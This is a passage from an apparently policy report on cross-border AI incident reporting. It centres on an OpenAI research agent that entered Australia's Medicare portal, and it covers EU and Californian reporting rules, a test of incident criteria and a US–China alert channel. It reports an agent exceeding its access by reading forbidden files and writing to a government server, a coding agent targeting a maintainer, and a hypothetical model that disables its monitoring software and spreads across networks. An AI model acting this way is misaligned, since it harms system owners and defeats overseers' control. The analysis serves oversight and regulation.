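The table sets Sweden's discovery of the Chernobyl fallout at Forsmark beside the Australian case.

| | Chernobyl, seen from Sweden | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Who detected it | Staff at Forsmark, then laboratories in several countries | OpenAI, in its own records |
| Who knew first | Soviet authorities, within hours | OpenAI, up to eight weeks afterward |
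| From event to first word from the source | Under three days, after Swedish questions | 12 weeks |
| From the source's knowledge to first word | Under three days | At least four weeks |
| From event to public knowledge | Under three days | 14 weeks |
| Harm in the affected country | Modest but measurable | None that officials have found |

Australia had no equivalent of Forsmark. A portal on the public internet normally keeps some record of the requests it receives, but nobody was looking until Australian investigators knew what to look for and began a forensic examination. Sweden had a milder form of this problem with the radiation gauges that nobody read until Monday. AsiaOne reports that Albanese's inquiry would examine why Australia's security agencies had missed the intrusion.

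OpenAI did better than the Soviet government in one respect, because it told Australia, without being asked, about something that Australia hadn't noticed and might never have. But this meant Australia depended on the company's goodwill, and if OpenAI had decided to say nothing, Australia would have had no way of knowing.

The most important difference is that for up to 54 of the roughly 83 days between the intrusion and the email, apparently nobody knew what OpenAI's agent had done, including OpenAI. A duty to notify can't shorten that part of the delay. OpenAI then took at least 29 more days to send the email. If it had faced the 24-hour deadline that the health regulations set for governments, Australia would have heard around 13 August, still almost two months after the intrusion.

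An agent's misconduct may be one run among billions, and the company will find it only if it searches, whereas a reactor's operators can hardly miss an explosion. Shortening those 54 days would require a safety standard for how companies monitor their agents, rather than a notification duty.

Australia acted even though the incident apparently did little harm. Albanese said on 25 September that there was no evidence of any harm, and in November he called the incident minor as far as privacy was concerned. He argued for acting because of what an agent might do next time on a more sensitive system. Marles called the breach "a warning about the technology being developed without safeguards". Australian ministers treated it as what the AI debate calls a warning shot. The 2017 cloud of ruthenium over Europe was also harmless and led to no new rule, so trivial harm doesn't usually produce a response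 like Australia's. Medicare's importance to Australians probably contributed to the response. Pearlman notes that it is one of the country's most prized institutions and holds medical information about most residents.

### Albanese's appeal at the United Nations

Albanese was in New York for the UN General Assembly when he announced the breach. In his address to the assembly, he called it unacceptable and backed an international effort on AI safeguards. Three days earlier, Australia had joined more than 20 other countries in a statement initiated by the leaders of Finland and Norway. Canada, Singapore and the European Commission also signed. Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* (2026) quotes the statement's central demand, that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control."

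The signatories issued their statement on 21 September, three days before the public first heard of the Australian breach, so this was not a repeat of 1986, when an accident in one country led to a call for common rules. Albanese's office had learned of the breach the weekend before the statement, so it may have strengthened Australia's resolve, but it can't have persuaded governments that didn't know about it. Some of them may have had the Hugging Face or wiki incidents in mind. Before announcing the breach, Albanese had also called for the United States and China to agree on a pact resembling the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

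The Queenslander's *PM boosts calls for global AI response after US hack* (2026) reported on 26 September that an OpenAI agent had also got into websites of the US education and commerce departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI disputed that this was a breach but accepted that the technology had behaved unpredictably. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the news showed why countries had to work together.

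The United States was both the agent's country of origin and one of the countries it had affected, so it now had a domestic reason to want stricter controls. Judging by earlier cases, this should have made cooperation more likely. Altman and other heads of AI companies had asked the UN that same week for some form of regulation, but President Trump used his UN speech to attack calls to slow AI down. He had said earlier, "Whoever wins AI, wins." The American government evidently judged that losing its lead to China would be worse than a few intrusions into its websites. The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents that September, which is a much smaller step than common rules for developers.

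### Australia's plan for a regulator

Australia moved faster at home, where the government began a rapid review of its own arrangements alongside the announcement on 24 September. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that within a week officials had also ordered departments to check the security of outdated computer systems. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that in October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to a parliamentary committee and described new internal safeguards.

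On 10 November Albanese said Australia would create an AI safety regulator. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) says it would enforce standards on every company that develops the most advanced models and wants to operate in Australia. Companies would have to do several things:

- keep security controls in place throughout a model's development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
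- notify the government rapidly of incidents, including "misaligned behavior"
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- adapt as the standards change

The same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review without publishing the review's findings. The recommendations are more cautious than the headlines about them. Under the one on incident reports, the government would "consider" making them mandatory and setting deadlines. Another would legally protect companies that promptly disclose incidents and near misses, so that they risk less by being honest, which is also an aim of the health regulations. Under a third, officials would explore a new offense for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. According to Bot Mutiny, which cites the Guardian, OpenAI won't face criminal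 penalties over the Medicare incident. It isn't clear that the intrusion broke any Australian law.

Albanese's description of Australia as a "first mover" is an exaggeration for incident reporting, since the EU already had a duty in force. Australia's plans also began before the breach. In a July media release (*AI in Australia's interests*), Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised a set of Australian standards for AI, and the government created an office to design them that month. The breach seems to have added the emphasis on reporting, the possible criminal offense and a good deal of urgency. SARS had a similar effect on health regulations that WHO was already revising.

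As of early December, the government planned to introduce the new law in parliament in 2027 and hadn't said how large the penalties would be.

### Where the two cases stalled

The Grok case passed the first three of the five steps from harm to rules faster than any earlier case. The images crossed borders, anyone could see them, and they came from a named account. At step 4, the EU, Britain, India and Brazil all saw their own citizens as victims. American politicians also objected, although US speech law made a federal rule harder to pass. The case stalled at step 5 because no international body was responsible for turning these complaints into a rule, and governments had little need to create such a body when each could act against X directly.

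The Medicare intrusion case broke down at an earlier step. An agent controlled from the United States acted inside an Australian system, but officials found no harm (step 1), and the source itself detected the incident (step 2). Strictly speaking, the case therefore had no transboundary visibility. Tracing the intrusion was easy only because OpenAI had admitted to it. At step 4, Australia felt exposed but has limited influence over AI development, while the United States, which has the most influence, opposed restrictions. At step 5, the affected countries had the General Assembly as a platform, but obtained only a statement.

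Australia is writing new rules anyway, which counts against the idea that governments act only on visible harm. But there is no international agreement so far, so Australia's rules don't contradict the claim that countries need visible harm to reach one.

### Are national rules a first step or a substitute?

The Australian government presents its plans as part of a wider international effort. The *Terms of Reference* that the prime minister's department (PM&C) wrote for the rapid review mentions Australia's work on "a global approach to common standards for safety incident reporting". National arrangements have spread before. The American nuclear operators' safety body did so through WANO, and American and British bank capital rules did so through the 1988 accord.

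The Grok case suggests that governments may respond separately even when harm is visible across borders. Each government used its own law, X made separate concessions, and pressure for a common rule faded once the affected countries had obtained what they could on their own.

Which of these happens to AI safety rules probably depends on what a rule requires and how much it costs. Suppose a company earns $40 million a year in Australia. Reporting incidents to the Australian regulator costs $1 million, so the company complies. Better monitoring of every agent it trains costs $100 million, and the company can't limit this to Australia because it trains each model once for the whole world. If only Australia requires the monitoring, the company is better off leaving. If 20 countries of the same size require it together, leaving them all would lose the company $800 million a year, so it pays for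 the monitoring.

In this example, Australia can get a reporting duty by itself but needs allies to get a costly standard. Australia also wouldn't be protected if a company left the Australian market. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal model that OpenAI was using for research, and it needed only an internet connection to reach Australian websites. Blocking a product worked tolerably well against Grok, but it wouldn't stop an agent like that. National rules are therefore a poor substitute for shared ones when the danger comes from how companies train and test models abroad.

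Australia's incident-reporting rules could still be a useful start, depending on details it has yet to settle. The EU gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the worst. If Australia adopts the same deadlines and definition of an incident, a company can send one report to both, and a third country can join easily. Otherwise, companies will have to prepare two different reports, and nobody will be able to combine the incident counts.

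## Rules and channels for reporting AI incidents to other countries

Australia learned that an AI agent had entered its Medicare portal only because OpenAI chose to send an email. A reporting rule makes such notice mandatory, which can make up for a missing observer at step 2 of the path from harm to rules. If a company must tell an authority what its records show, and the authority must tell the affected country, people there learn of a harm they would never have detected themselves.

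AI companies hold the best evidence of their products' failures and have little reason to publicize it. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and add that the people who could recognize the damage usually can't see what caused it. This is a good argument for mandatory reporting, but companies can report only what they have already found.

Suppose AI agents break into 100 foreign computer systems in a year. The agents' developers find 40 of the intrusions in their logs and voluntarily disclose 10. A strictly enforced duty to report known incidents would raise disclosures from 10 to 40, but the other 60 intrusions would stay hidden. The duty could also make companies search less, since each discovery would mean paperwork and perhaps a fine. If they found only 15, the duty would add five disclosures. A reporting duty therefore works better alongside a duty to monitor agents and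 some legal protection for companies that disclose promptly.

### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. They must report any "serious incident" to the authorities of the EU country where it happened. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these results:

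- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the Act, Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk rules until as late as December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. A delay would leave Article 73 with little to cover until those rules apply.

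The other duty, in Article 55, matters more for incidents like the one in Australia. It has applied since August 2025 and covers developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk," roughly the most capable ones. These developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines. OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused.

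California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents," which are much rarer than the EU's serious incidents. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They also include cases where a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model count only if they cause harm.

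| Rule | Deadline after the company learns of the incident | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | Authorities of the EU country where it happened |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
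| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police |

None of these rules requires anyone to notify a government outside the EU or the United States. Some reports still cross borders, because an American company with a model on the European market has to report to the EU. Within the EU, national authorities must pass Article 73 reports to the Commission. But Article 73 designates no authority to receive reports of incidents in Australia, and the AI Office has no duty to forward what it learns to the Australian government. California can share its reports with the federal government, and from 2027 it must publish an anonymized annual summary. A foreign government could learn from such a summary that an incident had occurred, but probably not that it had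 affected one of its own agencies.

### Testing eight criteria on ten incidents

A rule that did require notice abroad would need a test for which incidents qualify. Gomez and colleagues proposed one and tried it on real cases. They began with 27 possible considerations from AI law, incident databases and other fields, and reduced them to eight criteria that an assessor applies in order:

1. AI was a cause of the incident, with a stated level of confidence.
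2. The incident is not in an excluded field, such as military use where existing law leaves it out.
3. The incident is dangerous enough to escalate before anyone confirms harm. This covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, stolen model weights, and loss of control by the developer.
4. It shares a root cause with other recent incidents. If so, the assessor judges the whole group together.
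5. It did a recognized kind of harm, and the harm reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale.
6. Containing it requires international coordination.
7. It did permanent damage in one jurisdiction that affects others.
8. It was a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries.

The assessment has three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response. This applies if the incident meets criterion 3, or if the harm is at least severe and containing it takes more than one country. "Alert" means others should at least be told, typically because of a near miss. The assessor discards all other incidents.

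For each incident, Gomez and colleagues asked whether the criteria would have led to escalation and, if so, when and on what evidence. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see what would change the answer.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
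| Grok's sexualized images | Escalate | Severe when assessed as a group |
| Security researchers got into an exposed database of Moltbook, a site for AI agents, in under three minutes | Alert | Near miss |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Severe when assessed as a group |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert | Sign of a wider risk |
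| Alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Israel's reported use of AI to select military targets | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to tell authorities about a user's violent conversations before a school shooting | Discard | AI could have warned of the attack but didn't cause it |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Pattern, cross-border spread and irreversible damage |
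| A network of more than 280 pro-Kremlin websites planted disinformation for AI models to train on | Escalate | Pattern, cross-border spread and irreversible damage |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI played a clear part, such as the espionage campaign. The results for the Grok images and chatbot harm are less convincing. Gomez and colleagues report that both passed the severity test when they judged each group of cases together. But when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions, neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the framework has no way to combine those scores. A regulator applying the written criteria strictly might therefore have sent an alert instead of escalating.

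Putting AI's causal role first also has a drawback. WHO warned the world about SARS before it knew what the disease was, whereas this framework excludes an alleged poison plot because nobody has confirmed that AI was involved. Assessors could use the confidence levels to reduce this problem by accepting weak evidence when the possible harm is very large.

The study has other limits. The same team designed the framework, chose the ten incidents and judged the results, and it acknowledges that other assessors might have reached different answers. The team had no independent list of which incidents deserved an international response. It also lacked a large sample of routine failures, so the study can't show how often the criteria would raise false alarms. The study is more useful for finding gaps in a rule than for showing that the rule catches most incidents.

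### Four ways a rule can miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues compared their criteria with the EU AI Act and SB 53 as they stood in April 2026 and found four design patterns that lead to under-detection.

The first is to wait for confirmed harm. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer may notice the theft but will probably never see what the thieves do with the model. By the time someone connects an attack abroad to the stolen weights, it may be too late to prevent the worst damage. The health regulations avoid this by requiring a government to report a single case of smallpox, whatever its effects so far. Gomez and colleagues write that only California's rule on deceptive models currently applies without confirmed harm. That claim seems too strong, because the EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and expressly includes the theft of weights.

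Reporting rules can also miss harm by assessing every incident separately. SB 53 counts the harm from "a single incident," so a thousand small failures with the same cause may never qualify. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers computer failures at financial companies, requires those companies to add up incidents that share a root cause.

The third is to use legal thresholds that a company can't test in practice. An engineer who finds a problem can't easily tell whether it infringes "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights." California's numerical thresholds are much clearer but so high that a data breach causing documented psychological harm to 10,000 users could fall below them. The financial rules are a useful compromise, with tests such as whether an incident affected more than 100,000 clients, lasted over 24 hours or cost more than €100,000.

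The fourth is to look only for events with a beginning and an end, which leaves out the standing conditions described earlier.

Clearer triggers would not fix all of this, because a trigger also needs an agreed definition of the harm and the data to apply it. Even complete data from AI companies would miss some cases. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a plain-language account of the research, Gomez and Machado point out that intelligence agencies and journalists found some state influence campaigns that left no sign in any developer's systems.

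### Reporting a change in the rate of harm

An event-based rule applies when something has happened. A standing condition, such as chatbots reinforcing some users' delusions, always meets the cross-border criteria because the harm is already in many countries. If a company has to report whenever the criteria are met, it sends the same alert every day and everyone learns to ignore it. Exempting the company from reporting would keep the harm invisible, however bad it gets.

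Gomez and colleagues propose "tolerance-based monitoring", which banks already use for fraud. A bank expects to lose some money to fraud every month and investigates when losses exceed a set limit. AI companies would agree on categories of harm, continuously measure how often each occurs, and report when a rate rises sharply, stays high for a defined period or crosses a fixed limit.

Suppose OpenAI had to report any increase of more than 10% from its baseline figure of 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, about 560,000 people. If the rate rose to 0.08%, or 640,000 people, after a model update, the company would have to report the 14% increase. Regulators would then have a change with a date and a possible cause, which is closer to a focusing event than a steady rate of 0.07%.

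The choice of baseline determines whether a gradual rise is reported. If the company compares each month only with the month before, the rate could rise by 1% a month without ever triggering a report, and after two years it would be 27% higher. If the company compares each month with the original 0.07%, the same rise would trigger a report in the tenth month. Because the rule is based on rates, it also misses harm that grows with the number of users. If the chatbot's audience doubles and the rate stays the same, twice as many people are affected but no report is triggered.

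The more basic objection is that a baseline treats existing harm as normal. The first 560,000 people never trigger a report, although the chatbot may be making some of them worse. A fixed upper limit would help, but someone would have to decide how much harm is acceptable. Each developer now implicitly decides this for itself. Good baselines also require years of comparable data, which only a few companies could supply today.

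A change in the rate doesn't establish the cause either. That is acceptable for a notification duty, because an alert is meant to get other people to investigate, but an unexplained rise would be a poor basis for a fine.

### The US–China channel

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out American controls on chip exports and that China had not yet said whether it would accept. On 25 September, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced that they had agreed to set up such a system.

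The American announcement, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promises a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents." "SI" stands for "super intelligence," President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version, in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), has almost the same wording but uses "AI." Both versions also announce a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

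Neither text defines an incident, names the officials who would run the channel or sets a deadline for using it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what kinds of notifications each side would give the other. The governments agreed to create the channel but have not publicly committed to telling each other anything. This makes it weaker than the 1986 nuclear convention and more like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which let leaders exchange messages but didn't oblige them to send any.

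As the hotline comparison suggests, one country could use the channel to explain an AI error quickly to the other. In September CNN reported that an intelligence error generated by AI had nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. Chinese officials would have had no easy way to tell the error from a deliberate provocation, and a quick explanation might have prevented retaliation. Neither government's description of the channel mentions the episode, so there is no good basis for saying that it led to the agreement. It is also unclear whether the AI channel would handle such a case. The Chinese statement also says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, and that memorandum might cover an attempted boarding instead.

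American and Chinese officials held a first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before they face an emergency. The lapse of the Geneva talks supports this, since officials who haven't used a channel in quiet times may not trust it in a crisis.

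The November talks clarified the plan only a little. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would guard against misunderstandings between the two systems, and that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release." Such exchanges go beyond reporting accidents but fall far short of adopting a common standard. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also notes that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

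EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. By 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) sums up their difference in its headline. On 20 November Bessent told a television interviewer that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first applies this to "any military decisions" and then to "major" operations. The narrower version would leave many smaller decisions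 to machines, possibly including whether to stop a ship. The article reports nothing new about the incident channel.

The missing details will largely determine whether the channel is useful. Suppose an American AI agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese ministry's computers. If the United States warned China, it would admit the intrusion and reveal something about what American models can do. Staying silent would avoid both if China never noticed, but if China did notice, it might well assume that the United States had attacked it. If each government decides for itself which incidents count as serious, it will be tempted to stay silent about the ones that look most like attacks.

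Staffing and deadlines matter for the same reason. OpenAI's email to Services Australia sat unread for almost 36 hours. The delay did no known damage, but in a military crisis, a warning read 36 hours late could be useless. The IAEA's 1985 guidelines called for contact points staffed around the clock. An AI channel would need the same, along with staff who can tell a real technical failure from an excuse.

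### Applying the nuclear and health rules to the Australian breach

The 1986 nuclear convention and the 2005 health regulations are the most developed models for requiring one country to warn another. Both need some adapting to apply to the Medicare portal breach. The nuclear convention could apply if its list of covered activities included training and testing AI models, and if an agent's unauthorized actions counted as the "release."

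1. The activity took place under a member state's jurisdiction. Yes, because OpenAI is an American company.
2. A release occurred or was likely. Yes, because the agent got into files it had no permission to read.
3. The release crossed a border or might do so. Yes, because the portal belonged to Australia.
4. It could matter for safety in another state. This is arguable.

American officials could say that the portal held statistics and nobody was hurt, so the fourth condition was not met. Australian officials could reply that the agent had also written a file to a government server, and that an agent able to do that might have damaged something more important. The nuclear rule requires notice only if all four conditions are met, and the United States would be the first to judge whether they were, so the rule might not have required any notice.

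The health regulations use four questions, and two positive answers are enough:

| Question, adapted to AI | Answer in August 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the impact serious? | No | No known harm and no sensitive data |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes | An agent looking up public spending broke into a government website |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Yes | The agent had already acted abroad and could do so again elsewhere |
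| Is there a significant risk of restrictions? | Probably not | Few people knew about the incident |

These answers would have required notice. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August. If it had told the US government that day, and American officials had taken the full 48 hours to assess the report and another 24 to send a notification, it would have gone out by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI's email.

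However, the notice would have gone to an international body like WHO, which might have kept it confidential at first. An AI rule could adopt the lower reporting threshold of the health regulations and require countries to notify affected states directly, as the nuclear convention does.

Copying the four questions unchanged would produce too many notices, because almost any misbehavior by an agent is unexpected and almost any agent with an internet connection can act abroad. If OpenAI's review of billions of runs had turned up 5,000 trivial cases that met both conditions, the United States would have had to send 5,000 notices, and any important ones would have been easy to overlook. A better version might require a plausible route to serious harm, or let companies report minor cases together once a month.

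Today's rules would have helped Australia less. Article 73 wouldn't have applied, because the agent was an internal research model and the incident was outside the EU. SB 53 probably wouldn't have either, since nobody was hurt and no public account suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. The EU code might have required a report to the AI Office by 17 August, if the intrusion counted as a serious cybersecurity breach and the code covered the model. Gomez and colleagues' criteria would have led to at least a near-miss alert, or to immediate escalation if an agent ignoring its limits counts as a loss of control.

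Both treaties also rely on the source country's government knowing what has happened. A government usually hears about a reactor accident quickly because it licenses and inspects the plant. It may not learn of an AI agent's intrusion unless the developer reports it, so any treaty on AI incidents would depend on national laws that require companies to report to their own governments first.

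## Which AI failures could lead to common international standards

Warning other governments promptly lets them protect their own systems, but it doesn't change how companies build or use AI. Changing that takes common standards, and the AI failures of 2026 haven't led to any. The six failures below are hypothetical, and the estimates of their likely results are judgments based on how governments responded to earlier accidents.

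### An agent that spreads through networks in many countries

An AI agent could copy itself onto computers in 60 countries and use them for its own tasks, slowing hospital systems and leaving companies with large bills for computing they never ordered. Security companies and national cyber response teams would probably notice within days.

How investigators could prove an AI agent's role would depend on where its model runs. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company can find the account the agent uses and cut it off. If the agent carries its own copy of an open model, investigators could identify the model by comparing files, but they still might not learn who released the agent or whether anyone meant it to spread. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an exercise that the research organization RAND ran four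 times with different participants, who played senior American officials facing a massive cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Rapid analysis of AI and cyber evidence was one of the three capabilities the participants most wanted.

If an AI agent spread by accident, nearly every government would feel exposed, including those of the United States and China. After WannaCry, governments were reluctant to restrict hacking tools that their own intelligence agencies used. They would be less reluctant to restrict an agent like this, because no agency wants software it can't control. The bigger obstacle is that no existing body has the authority to set rules for AI developers worldwide.

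In November 1988, a graduate student released a computer worm that disabled several thousand machines, a large share of the early internet. The US government funded an emergency response team within weeks, other countries set up their own, and the teams formed an international network in 1990. They exchange warnings but have never set binding standards for software. An AI agent that spread from computer to computer would probably also lead first to an emergency network and a duty to report.

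### A market crash driven by AI trading

Everyone would see the prices fall, and exchanges keep records of every order, so regulators could find out who had sold, but finding out why would take longer. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell about 9% and recovered most of the loss within an hour. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader in London with contributing to the crash.

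AI could make harm harder to attribute. Suppose 40 investment funds in 12 countries use the same model and, based on its output, all sell on the same afternoon. Each fund may have acted sensibly and broken no rule, but the harm came from the funds acting alike, which no single fund could see.

All the major economies would feel exposed to a financial shock caused by AI, and they already have bodies that could respond, including the Financial Stability Board, the Basel Committee and the International Organization of Securities Commissions. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest extending the Financial Stability Board's crisis arrangements to cover such shocks. They conclude that comprehensive rules are most likely to follow economic and infrastructure crises that hit all the major powers equally.

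The history of bank regulation suggests that a financial crash could lead to common international standards, but not that they would be comprehensive. Financial regulators could limit automated trading or require funds to test their models, but they have no authority over how an AI company trains a model. Of the six failures, a crash is probably the most likely to produce common standards, but those standards would apply to finance. The 2010 crash, which led mainly to American trading limits, also suggests that a quick recovery would weaken the pressure for common standards.

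### Outages from a shared AI provider

Suppose a faulty update to one AI system stops card payments in 30 countries and blacks out two regional power grids. Customers would notice at once. Because the failures were simultaneous, investigators would suspect a common supplier, much as infections among guests led them to a hotel in the SARS outbreak, and the supplier's records could confirm the link.

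Of two past outages that crossed borders, only one led to common standards. In July 2024, an update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals in many countries. The company found the fault within hours, but no common international standard followed. In August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. A joint American and Canadian task force traced it to Ohio, where trees had touched power lines and a software fault had silenced control-room alarms. The United States made its voluntary reliability standards mandatory in 2007, and most Canadian provinces enforce the same ones.

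The two countries could do this because they share a grid, already had an organization that wrote standards, and were each exposed to blackouts from the other's failures. An AI provider's customers may have much less in common. If an American provider failed, countries that used Chinese systems would suffer little and might see the outage as a reason to avoid American AI. Payments have a better-prepared forum than power does, because central bankers already meet to set payment standards, while most power rules are national or regional.

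The location of the outage would also affect how much attention it got. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares two cyberattacks. One cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015 and made little lasting impression outside the security community. The other, in 2021, did not reach the control systems of the Colonial Pipeline in the United States, but it led to panic buying of fuel and involved the White House. The analysis attributes the difference to disruption of everyday life, but it probably also mattered that the people waiting for fuel were American voters.

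### An epidemic begun with AI help

If someone used AI to help make a pathogen, hospitals would detect the disease and laboratories could identify the pathogen, but this would not necessarily reveal that someone had made it, let alone that AI had helped. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, investigators took almost seven years to name the army scientist they held responsible, even though they had the letters and a known strain to work with.

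An AI company's records might prove the connection, but *Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives reasons they might not. The company may not have kept the conversations, or may prefer to conceal them. The user may have divided the work among several accounts and models, or avoided monitored models.

To blame AI for an outbreak, investigators would have to establish that someone made the pathogen, that the person used AI, and that they would have failed without it. If investigators were 80% sure of the first claim, 70% sure of the second given the first, and 50% sure of the third given the other two, the chance that all three were true would be 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 28%. A government that opposed AI rules could easily dispute the case. Arresting a suspect who had saved their AI conversations would make the case harder to dispute, but an international response can't depend on that happening.

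If someone used AI to help cause an epidemic, every country would feel exposed to the disease, and WHO's members could agree on standards for surveillance or laboratory safety. But WHO has no authority over AI companies, and the treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which draws on another exercise, lists better biological surveillance and early warning among the capabilities that governments need. The most likely rules would make any epidemic easier to detect, which is valuable, but they might not make AI models harder to misuse.

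### A military clash after an AI error

Suppose an AI system mistakes a routine naval exercise for an attack, and a ship opens fire. The victims' government would know immediately who had fired. It would need the attacker's software records to learn that AI had caused the mistake, and those records would be secret. The attacker would also have a reason to blame a machine for a deliberate attack, so the victims' government might not believe even a truthful explanation.

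Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis is unlikely to lead to common standards if governments can blame a particular actor for it. A country whose sailors died because of a rival's AI might decide that it needs faster AI of its own. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* adds that militaries benefit too much from AI to turn against it easily. An estimated 80,000 American personnel use Maven, a military AI system, and language models have increased its targeting speed fivefold.

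But governments that blame each other for a disaster can still agree on rules. In September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The United States and the Soviet Union accused each other bitterly. The following May, members of the International Civil Aviation Organization agreed to amend the Chicago Convention to prohibit the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Nearly every government had passengers to protect, and the new rule could be added to an existing convention.

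In 1972, after years of collisions and dangerous maneuvers, the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for ships operating close together. An error by a military AI system could lead two rivals to adopt similar rules, such as requiring a person to approve any shot. These rules would govern how militaries use AI without giving either side access to the other's models, so they would be easier to accept than inspections.

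### Loss of control inside one company

Suppose a company's model disables the software that monitors it and keeps working on the company's own servers for nine days before staff shut it down. The company has proof of this in its records, which in such cases are often more detailed than the evidence investigators would have after a public disaster. But nobody outside the company is harmed, so no harm crosses a border, and outsiders may never hear of the incident.

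American aviation had a similar problem in 1974. A United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach instruction near Washington and narrowly avoided hitting a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Six weeks later, a Trans World Airlines crew made the same mistake and all 92 people on board died. The United States then created a confidential system, run by NASA, through which crews from every airline could report near misses.

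Even a company that wanted to raise the alarm might not know when to. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. Governments that learned of such an incident would have reason to worry about their own AI companies. Europe's AI Office might receive a report, and the national AI safety institutes could study it, but neither could impose a worldwide standard.

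| Failure | 1. Harm crosses border | 2. Outsiders detect it | 3. AI's role and source traced | 4. Powerful states exposed | 5. Body able to act | Likeliest international result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading agent | Yes | Within days | AI's role, but perhaps not who released it | Yes | Weak | Emergency network and reporting duty |
| Market crash | Yes | At once | Partly, after months | Yes | Strong | Standards for AI in finance |
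| Provider outage | Yes | At once | Yes | Depends on supplier | Strong for payments, regional for power | Standards for critical suppliers |
| Epidemic | Yes | Yes, as disease | Doubtful | Yes | WHO for disease, none for AI | Better disease surveillance |
| Military clash | Yes | At once | AI's role known mainly to the attacker | Yes | Direct talks | Rules between rivals, or none |
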